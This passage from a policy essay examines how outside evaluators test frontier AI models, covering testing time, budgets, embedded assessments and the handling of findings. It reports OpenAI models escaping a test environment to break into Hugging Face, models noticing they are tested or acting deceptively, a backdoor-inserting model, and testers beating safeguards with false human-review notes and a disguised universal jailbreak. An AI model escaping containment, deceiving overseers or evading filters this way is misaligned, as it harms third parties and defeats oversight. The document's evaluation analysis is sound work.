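| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Seven days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release |

UK AISI received an early version of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic launched the model on 29 September. Charnock and colleagues say UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with it. The last row comes from TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times described Mythos 5.1 as the first major model a developer had kept from UK AISI before launch, although Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it.

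These periods are not fully comparable, because some count days of work and others count days of access. UK AISI also knew Anthropic's earlier models well, so it could spend its week running scenarios it had already prepared. It found that Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it might be in a test. The obvious next step was to build more realistic scenarios and test again, but that is hard to do in the few days before a launch.

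Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with more time can design tests for a particular model, fix faults in them and run them again. The extra time reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, since a team that can't repeat a surprising result must either report it unconfirmed or leave it out. But the developer has to assign staff to oversee a longer test and may have to delay the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard terms and a single contact person at the company would save some of that effort.

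The European Union's code of practice sets a minimum of 20 business days, about four weeks, for most evaluations. The US executive order of June 2026 allows the government up to 30 days with a model. UK AISI had five working days with Sonnet 4.5 before launch day, a quarter of the European minimum.

### What a short test can miss

Time limits how often evaluators can try each task, and abilities that appear rarely take many attempts to find. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The chance of seeing the ability is about 18% with ten attempts, the number behind many of the institutes' scores in 2024, and about 87% with a hundred.

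| True success rate | Chance of seeing it in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | About 3 million |

A 2% success rate is enough to be dangerous if the attacker loses little by failing. At that rate, a criminal who can make 149 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and may have months to make them.

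Suppose an evaluator has 50 such tasks, each attempt takes two hours and costs $20 in computing, and the developer allows 20 attempts to run at once. Making 149 attempts at every task would take 31 days and cost $149,000. In one week, running day and night and leaving no time to fix the tests or read the results, the evaluator could make 33 attempts at each task, which gives only a 49% chance of noticing a 2% success rate on any one of them.

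More computing power can make up for a short testing period. If the developer allowed 100 attempts at once, all 7,450 attempts would take just over six days. A limit on simultaneous attempts can therefore restrict a test as much as the release date does.

Skill can have the same effect for less money. If a specialist gave the model better tools and instructions and raised its success rate from 2% to 10%, 29 attempts at each task would be enough. With the original limit of 20 attempts at once, the whole set would again take about six days and cost $29,000. The specialist would need time to develop those improvements, so an evaluator with only a week would have to start on an earlier version of the model.

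More attempts help much less with extremely rare behaviour. In its system card for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic describes a model that inserts a security backdoor about once in every million requests for code. Testing before release involves far fewer requests than real use, so this behaviour could probably go unnoticed beforehand. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts through one set of tests for harmful actions. Even if every prompt had been a request for code, the chance of seeing one of these backdoors would have been only about 5%. Evaluators are more likely to find such a backdoor by examining the model's internals or by monitoring its use after release.

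In the same tests, Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice in the half of the prompts where it answered without extended reasoning, and never in the other half. As a rule of thumb, if something doesn't happen in *n* independent attempts, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. For 26,000 prompts, that is about one in 8,700. This limit applies only to situations like the ones tested, and the model often considered that it might be in a test. Another 26,000 prompts of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't solve that problem.

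### Whether six months still makes sense

Developers now replace models so quickly that a six-month test could outlast the model's time at the frontier. SecureBio tested versions of GPT-5.5 in early April 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 in late June and launched two GPT-6 models in September. A six-month test that started when SecureBio's did would have ended in October, when GPT-5.5 was already two generations behind.

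If every model had to undergo six months of testing before release, developers could still release new ones as often as they do now, each six months later than planned, but evaluators would need many more staff. Five developers that each released four models a year would have ten models in testing at any time, compared with one or two if each test took four weeks. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so it could assign about ten to each model if they did no other work.

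Delay has other drawbacks. People who defend computer systems would get useful tools later, while developers outside the scheme could release rival models immediately. The developer could also use the model internally during the delay, so the public wouldn't be protected from every danger. But Anderljung and colleagues point out that users have often discovered a model's abilities only after release, sometimes by connecting it to other software. Six months would give evaluators a better chance of finding such abilities before release.

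Giving evaluators six months of access to each new generation of models is more reasonable than requiring a six-month wait before every release, which is hard to defend now that many releases are modest updates. Evaluators could start while the model was in training, build and correct their tests on early versions, and then have at least four weeks with a version close to the final one. Later updates could get a shorter test unless they showed an unexpected jump in ability. This would keep most of the benefit of a long test, but only if the developer gave evaluators access well before it had a product to launch.

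### What the institutes can spend

The British institute has far more money than the American one, CAISI. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. ABC News reported in November 2026 that this was about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million.

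UK AISI began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but the government has announced that it will join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) credited the institute with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October the government announced a package that includes another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute has to spread that money over several years, its annual budget will rise by much less.

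American politicians have proposed several larger budgets for CAISI:

- $20 million a year, in a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, which the House science committee approved unanimously.
- $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, up from $11 million, in the administration's budget request.
- About $100 million a year, the amount that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need.

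Obernolte offered an amendment to provide the $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. The cost does depend on how deeply the center tests each model. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, CAISI's current budget would cover about 20 of the simplest audits, or continuous auditing of perhaps three companies.

According to Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, NIST would use part of the increase to $28 million to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to analyse Chinese models. Some of the money would also go towards speeding up innovation and spreading American AI abroad, so the testing budget would grow by less than the full increase. The same budget request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

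The US government can spend more on testing than CAISI's budget alone. The executive order gives the main role in measuring hacking ability to the NSA and other agencies, which have their own funds and staff. Testing for biological and chemical dangers depends more on CAISI, so a small CAISI budget could limit it more than it limits hacking tests.

### Who supplies the computing power

Computing costs can quickly use up a small institute's budget. Forty sets of tests like the $149,000 one above would cost CAISI about $6 million, more than half its annual funding. Free credits from developers would solve that problem, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest. But a developer can also reduce the credits it gives, so an agreement should fix the amount before testing starts and guarantee it whatever the results.

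Governments can also build their own computers. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* mentioned Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer the British government was already planning when it founded the institute. The machine opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. A public supercomputer can run models with published weights, such as many of the Chinese ones. It can't run a closed model unless the developer hands over the weights, so the developers of the leading American models control the computing capacity even when the institute pays for it.

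OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab model credits worth up to £200 million, much more computing than most evaluators could hope for. HM Treasury announced the credits alongside the money for UK AISI. The lab will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats, so the credits are not for testing the companies' models, but they do show that developers can afford generous contributions.

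### Knowledge that only governments hold

Anderljung and colleagues use biological weapons as their example of deep expertise. Evaluators probably need to know how to prevent such weapons from spreading and what harm different pathogens can cause, and perhaps only a few government bodies employ people with that knowledge. A university biologist can tell whether a model's answer is good biology, but judging whether it would bring someone closer to a working weapon may require knowing facts that governments keep secret because they are dangerous.

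The same difficulty is greater when testing models on nuclear weapons. Governments classify much of the information about weapon design, and an evaluator who doesn't know the correct answer can't mark the model's. Giving private testers a list of correct answers would risk its theft. Government staff with security clearance are therefore the natural choice to run these tests.

Much of the knowledge about hacking is public, and private companies employ many experts, but intelligence agencies know more about how hostile states attack real networks. US AISI drew on that knowledge in its 2024 test of o1, when specialists from CISA and the NSA read the records of the model's attempts. Specialists can notice things that an automatic score misses, such as a trick that would work only in a puzzle, or something worrying the model did before failing at the last step.

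Specialists are scarce, and reading the records of a test takes much less of their time than running one, so it is a sensible way to use them. But specialists who join only at that stage can only criticise an unrealistic task, not replace it. They would be more useful if they also helped to design the tasks.

UK AISI has a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, took this as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) warned that such uses have serious risks of their own. An evaluator can work with defence scientists without promoting military AI, but a defence ministry is also a potential customer for these models, and its scientists will know more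 about threats to the state than about harm to patients or job applicants.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed using government-funded research centres as outside assessors, which would make more of this expertise available. The centres' agreements with the government restrict work for other clients, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts and technical staff. With the review limited to 30 days, the centres would have to work alongside the NSA instead of waiting for it to finish.

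Even on biological risk, some of the expertise is outside government. Specialists at private organisations like SecureBio may be enough for many questions, such as whether a model gives a novice useful laboratory advice. Governments have the greatest advantage when the correct answer is secret.

### Other disciplines, cultures and languages

No single team can know everything relevant to a general-purpose model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore call for evaluators from a wide range of institutions, cultures, demographic groups, languages and disciplines. An expert in viruses might not notice that a model gives poor legal advice to tenants, and someone who doesn't know Kiswahili can't judge its answers in that language.

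The government institutes have concentrated on a narrower set of risks. Peter Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, wrote in a letter explaining UK AISI's new name that the institute's focus included fraud and child sexual abuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Assessing these risks requires several kinds of specialist, but they do not include discrimination or the effects of AI on work.

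Social harms can be as hard to test for as weapons. In Anthropic's search for subtle biases in Sonnet 4.5, a fictional user claimed that 10% of Americans lacked vitamin D, and the model replied that the true figure was 25–40%. When the user claimed 70%, the model gave 5–25%. Either answer might look reasonable by itself, so a tester had to compare the two to see that the model was leaning away from the user's claim. Anthropic concluded that finding such biases requires careful work across many conversations.

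Testing for some social harms also requires professional knowledge. Anthropic wrote a small set of tests by hand to see whether the model would flatter or encourage users with severe mental illness or delusions. An outside team checking those results would need a clinician, because a programmer may not recognize that a kind-sounding reply could reinforce a delusion.

A case from 2026 shows that testing a model is different from predicting its effects. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that UK AISI's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. Her remark doesn't show that the institute had tested that version of Grok or looked for the problem, and the institute has no power to stop a release. Any images of children would fall within the focus on crime that Kyle described, but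 images of adults might not. A tester could discover in an afternoon that a model will make such images. Predicting that users would make millions of them requires knowledge of how people behave on social networks, which a weapons expert is unlikely to have.

Running the earlier set of 50 tasks in ten languages would take ten times as many attempts, cost about $1.5 million and last ten months under the same limit on simultaneous use. An evaluator with a fixed budget would have to make fewer attempts in each language and would miss more of the rare successes. Sharing the work among countries would help. Kenya's institute has already translated test data into Kiswahili for a joint exercise, but an institute also needs access to the models and enough computing power to run its own tests.

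### Finding and keeping evaluators

Governments need more than money to get enough qualified evaluators, because they compete with AI companies for the same people. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House science committee that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop reported that he wanted CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" (limited periods of public service).

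Such periods suit people who would accept a lower salary for two years but not for a whole career, and they bring in current knowledge from the companies. They also create turnover. A center with 40 specialists who each stayed two years would have to replace 20 of them every year. If each needed three months to learn the center's methods, the specialists would spend an eighth of their working time in training. Some would return to the companies whose models they had tested, which makes the rules on conflicts of interest more important.

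The American center has lost staff and two directors, according to ABC News. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. Supporters of closer ties to the White House hope they will bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings. Even if neither happened, losing the daily work of three experienced people would matter to a body with a $10 million budget.

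UK AISI has done better. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that it has brought leading technical specialists into government despite paying less than the private sector. They consider these specialists its most important asset and warn against giving them too many jobs, arguing that the institute should not become a research funder or lead the government's own use of AI. The institute says it already supports outside research with more than £15 million in grants.

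Anderljung and colleagues want governments to fund research programmes that train evaluators outside AI companies. This is compatible with the warning about overstretched staff if another public body manages the grants, because the institute's specialists could then advise on scarce skills without reading hundreds of applications.

Shared software can also help a small workforce do more. UK AISI publishes Inspect, a free set of tools for building and running evaluations, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that continued government support for Inspect would reduce costs for new firms and help them find staff who already know the tools. They also propose that Britain's accreditation service certify firms that meet a high standard, which would help government departments decide whom to hire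 but wouldn't train more evaluators.

Automation can replace some of the labour, because a program can score thousands of conversations in hours that a person would need weeks to read. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used an AI "auditor" that talked with the model in a wide range of situations and scored its behaviour. The company described the results as broad but noisy, and used them alongside scenarios that experts had built by hand. It also used an older Claude model to grade some answers in other tests.

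AI graders also need checking. In one test, Anthropic asked four Claude models to choose the best poem from a group, each labelled with the AI model that had supposedly written it. All four favoured poems labelled with their own name, though Sonnet 4.5 did so least. An evaluator who uses an AI grader should therefore hide which model wrote each answer and have a specialist mark a random sample of the same answers. If the grader and the specialist often disagree, the evaluator can't rely on the automatic scores, however many conversations they cover.

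## Scrutiny inside the company and after release

Even a skilled and well-funded team can miss a danger if it tests at the wrong time. Anderljung and colleagues want outsiders to examine a frontier model during development, before deployment and after deployment, because the developer makes different decisions at each stage.

During development, the developer decides whether to train the model, whether to continue or change the training, and how well to protect the model from theft. Outside tests during training can show whether the model's abilities are outgrowing the developer's safety measures. They can also show whether the developer is keeping its promises, such as a "responsible scaling policy", in which a developer states when it would be too dangerous to continue without better protection. Faults may also be cheaper to fix at this stage.

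Before deployment, the developer decides whether to release the model and in what form. Evaluators can imitate an attacker, look for weak safeguards and help the developer work out what to tell customers about the model's limits. After deployment, the developer may need to strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or recall the model, so evaluators look for previously unknown abilities and for the model's effects on the world.

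The government institutes have mostly tested closed models shortly before release, although Anthropic also gave them access to its systems at various stages of development in 2025.

### What a test before release can miss

A company's most capable model may not be available to customers. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered an unreleased model called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares it with two released models on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. He can think of several good reasons not to release such a model, including that it might be too dangerous. But a government review that begins when a company plans a release, as under the American executive order, would not cover a model that the company does not plan to release.

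Even if the company does release the model, the review may come late. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, puts 1,000 copies of it to work on its own code and experiments, and releases it in May. If the government tests the model in April, the copies will already have had three months to do damage, however good the test is.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment inside the company and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The nonprofit Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the incident happened much earlier in development.

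Apollo also points out that many risks depend on the company's practices as much as on the model. Two companies could run identical models, one on a closed network with constant monitoring and the other with unmonitored internet access. A test of the model alone would give both the same score.

Some warning signs may also disappear before the model is finished. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Jacob Charnock, Anderljung and six others, September 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model remarked on being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one part of its training. A model could also start to reason about working against its developer and later learn to leave that reasoning unwritten. An evaluator who saw only the final version would find no trace of it, but might notice the change by comparing versions from different points in training.

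### What an embedded assessment is

Charnock and colleagues define an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators have access comparable to that of employees who do similar work, including access to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. They can test the safeguards the company actually uses, ask the engineers who built them how the safeguards work, and compare the test results and the engineers' answers with the written policy.

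Resident inspectors are common in other industries. The US banking regulator keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and the nuclear regulator places at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. International nuclear inspectors work under tighter limits. They may visit only agreed points within a site, the host country must approve each inspector individually, and its officials may accompany them.

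Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the banking precedent when he promised embedded evaluators in September 2026. The comparison is accurate about where the evaluators sit and what they can see, but it overstates their power. Bank examiners have a legal right to be there, so a bank can't send them home. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its access is still useful because evaluators can notice and report faults without a regulator's authority.

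### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle before they begin.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents; limits on what those agents can reach; whether models behave as intended | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | Testing systems; questioning staff; reading documents | All three |
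| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they have answered their questions; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | If they can't stay continuously, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on them in advance |
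| What do they publish? | Nothing; the fact that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears of serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior safety employee; the board; a government body | The senior employee, then the board, and eventually government in the gravest cases |

The three ways of gathering information are most useful together because each can expose errors in the others. For example, an engineer may mention an exception to a safeguard that is documented as covering every agent, and a test can then show how large the exception is. Interviews alone would be a poor guide because staff may censor themselves when an outsider is present, or move awkward conversations elsewhere.

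The timing of a review affects how far anyone can trust a good result. A developer that schedules its own reviews may invite evaluators when it expects to do well. A fixed schedule prevents that but gives the company time to prepare. Unannounced visits would show normal conditions better, but evaluators need vetting, computers and access to systems, which are hard to arrange without warning. A permanent team of evaluators avoids most of these problems and can check whether the company's fixes still work months later.

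Continuous assessment requires many specialists. Five companies each hosting a permanent team of six would need 30, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation groups might have to take staff away from testing models before release. They still consider continuous assessment worthwhile because AI companies change their internal systems so often. Where there are too few evaluators, they would accept periodic reviews without a fixed end date, but only as a temporary measure.

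They also want developers to give evaluators any information they ask for, or explain their specific reason for refusing. This rightly puts the burden on the developer, since an outsider often can't prove that a document matters before reading it.

### The first two cases

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses, although METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) judged that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

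The exercise contributed to a wider pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and answered a detailed questionnaire about how they used and monitored AI. This let METR compare the four companies, though it sent a researcher inside only one of them.

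The second case followed the Hugging Face break-in. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that cannot be fully trusted, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, and OpenAI agreed to the extra visits so they could clear up questions from earlier drafts of their report.

The investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine data from the company's infrastructure. Their main evidence was about 1,300 records of agents at work and 1.2 million message-board entries. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records. Reading one entry every ten seconds for eight hours a day, a person would need more than 400 days to read them all, so the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. That analysis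 cost about $400,000 in computing, equal to 4% of CAISI's annual budget.

The investigators still concluded that one of the models' main reasons for acting as they did was a drive to understand how the software scoring them worked. An outsider could hardly have reached that conclusion from the finished product. But without access to the model, the investigators couldn't recreate the situation and change one detail at a time to see what caused the behaviour. METR fairly called the result a "brief independent investigation".

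### The standing arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since moved beyond single visits. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the team's six members have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports but can remove some kinds of confidential information. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

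OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September as well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors with narrower assignments:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, testing and internal use.
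- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will look especially for failures that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will spend six weeks from early December judging how well OpenAI's internal tests detect faults such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and correct training.

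Goodfire's work fits the 2023 definition of external scrutiny least well. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire plans to publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

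Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and many records of earlier tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI will decide whether they get it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, so readers will learn what the company refused. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and release-based testing also leaves those models out.

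NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes further limits. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with doubts about a safety test may therefore say nothing.

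OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Caution is reasonable in a first pilot, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. But OpenAI had promised employee-like access only two months earlier, and Anthropic had already begun to provide it.

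### What METR learned at Anthropic

The October arrangement led within three weeks to a major report, METR's 5 November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. At that pace, three months bring as much progress as six did before, which strengthens the case for continuous assessment.

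Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, meaning one with a clear goal and a clear way to judge the result, but is much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. METR's estimate therefore doesn't mean that every part of Anthropic's research has doubled in speed. The evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Readers can't resolve that uncertainty themselves because of Anthropic's redactions.

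METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

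METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was correct, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This is a small example of how outside scrutiny can catch statements that are accurate but misleading.

METR needed only the unredacted report to find that problem. It had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February report in the same way and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). A company that isn't ready to host evaluators could therefore still let them read its unredacted reports. Estimating the current pace of research took much closer access, because the evidence was internal and nobody had yet summarised it for outsiders.

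### What worries developers

Developers are most concerned about trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion in October included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure seems reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR couldn't work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and very few groups could replace it.

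An embedded evaluator may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the assessment. However, Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site is safer in other ways than remote access, because evaluators use company computers and passwords don't have to leave the building. Developers can log what evaluators open, check what they take away, and require them to wait before joining a competitor.

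Evaluators take their own precautions. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

A second worry for developers is that evaluators will find something embarrassing or illegal. A court might also demand the evaluators' notes, as one did when it ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the developer of such a demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but Charnock and colleagues say that developers will largely have to accept the remaining risk. They are right, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would reassure nobody. But while assessments are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take this risk, which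 is an argument for requiring them of all developers.

Developers also have to spend staff time vetting evaluators, setting up their access and answering their questions. Much of this work resembles what they already do for new employees. An incident can be far more disruptive. OpenAI said that it slowed model development for a time after the Hugging Face break-in, and that the delays to its research were costly.

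### What the institutes do after release

None of the assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI have named is a government institute. The institutes can still test a model after release, and the 2024 US agreements provided for this. Anyone can query a public product without the developer's help, but an institute that wants a helpful-only version still has to ask the developer for it.

Companies and hospitals can use CAISI's published tests of Chinese models with public weights to learn what an attacker may now be able to do, but the tests can't lead to a recall. Testing after release has more practical value for a closed American model, because the results could still lead the developer to change its filters or cut off some users.

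A limited release can prevent even testing as an ordinary customer. Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, and the institute couldn't test it as a customer either, because only selected American organisations could use it.

Some dangers are much easier to find after release because so many people are using the model. The model in the earlier example, which inserts a security backdoor once in every million requests for code, would insert about ten a day if customers sent it ten million such requests daily. Nobody could read that many answers, so a program would have to screen them all and pass suspicious cases to a person. Only the developer has the records of these conversations. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators examine them, with automatic graders reading large numbers of conversations and people checking a sample.

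## What happens to the findings: publication, escalation and legal duties

Testing a model before release protects people only once someone with the power to act learns what the tests found. The same is true of a program that flags suspicious conversations.

Suppose a government institute tests a model ten days before its planned release. The institute finds that the helpful-only version can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a virus, and that the finished product can do the same when jailbroken. Several things should then happen, and different people can prevent each one.

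| What should happen | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|
| The institute tells the developer's testing staff | The institute's own government, if it classifies the finding |
| The testing staff tell senior managers or the board | Anyone in between who thinks the problem is minor |
| The institute tells ministers and security agencies | The head of the institute |
| The developer improves the safeguards or delays the release | The developer |
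| The institute publishes what it found | The institute, its ministers, or the developer if their agreement allows it to object |

A private evaluator has fewer options. ARC had no right to share its findings on GPT-4, and Anthropic could redact METR's.

In the 2024 joint tests, the developers had the initial findings before release, but the institutes published their findings only after release, 28 days later for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days later for o1. That was too late for anyone outside the companies and the two governments to use the findings to argue for a delay, though customers could still use them to decide how far to trust a model they already had.

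### Why the institutes gave no verdict

Both 2024 reports have a disclaimer that readers should not treat the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". US AISI and UK AISI explained that they had tested a narrow set of abilities with methods that were still developing, and that the released version might differ from the one they tested. They added that judging how likely and how serious a harm is would require information that the tests did not cover.

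The institute has sound scientific reasons for not judging whether a model is fit for release. A hacking score doesn't measure how many criminals will use the model or how well their targets can defend themselves. But this leaves the judgment to the developer alone.

ABC News compares AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. A carmaker therefore knows in advance what its car must withstand. The AI institutes ran tests and published some of the data, but there was no standard for a model to meet.

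An institute could say more by reporting whether its evidence supports a developer's claim that a model is below the danger threshold in the developer's own responsible scaling policy. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would find it harder to do so based on a claim that the institute had publicly contradicted.

UK AISI tested the upgraded Sonnet in biology but said it was not publishing the findings "at this time", and gave no reason. The biology section of the US AISI and UK AISI report on o1 also contains only American results.

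Withholding every biology result is safer than withholding only the alarming ones. If UK AISI published its biology results only when they were reassuring, a missing section would alert the public to a possible danger, but it would also alert anyone looking for a model that could help with a weapon. The drawback of withholding them all is that readers can't tell whether UK AISI found a serious danger or none at all. UK AISI could have reduced this problem by describing its methods or by naming the officials who had received the full results.

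### Faults that developers fixed

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described faults that the institutes had found and the companies had fixed. OpenAI's account included two security flaws that CAISI had discovered in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's engineers first thought the product's other protections would stop anyone from exploiting the flaws. CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. An attacker could then control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

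Anthropic reported that government testers had bypassed its safeguards with false notes that a human had already reviewed the conversation. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak, which works for many kinds of harmful request, by disguising the conversation so that the company's filters didn't recognise it. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack.

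These accounts are good evidence that institute testing makes products safer. The first also shows why outsiders help, since the company's own engineers had dismissed the flaws. But the companies chose which faults to describe, and both had reason to pick ones they had repaired. Such faults are also easier to act on than a dangerous ability, which might require delaying the release. Neither account describes a company postponing a release because of an institute's findings.

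### The recall of Fable 5

In the best-documented case of a finding that took a model off the market, researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Anthropic's Fable 5 that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyberdefence.

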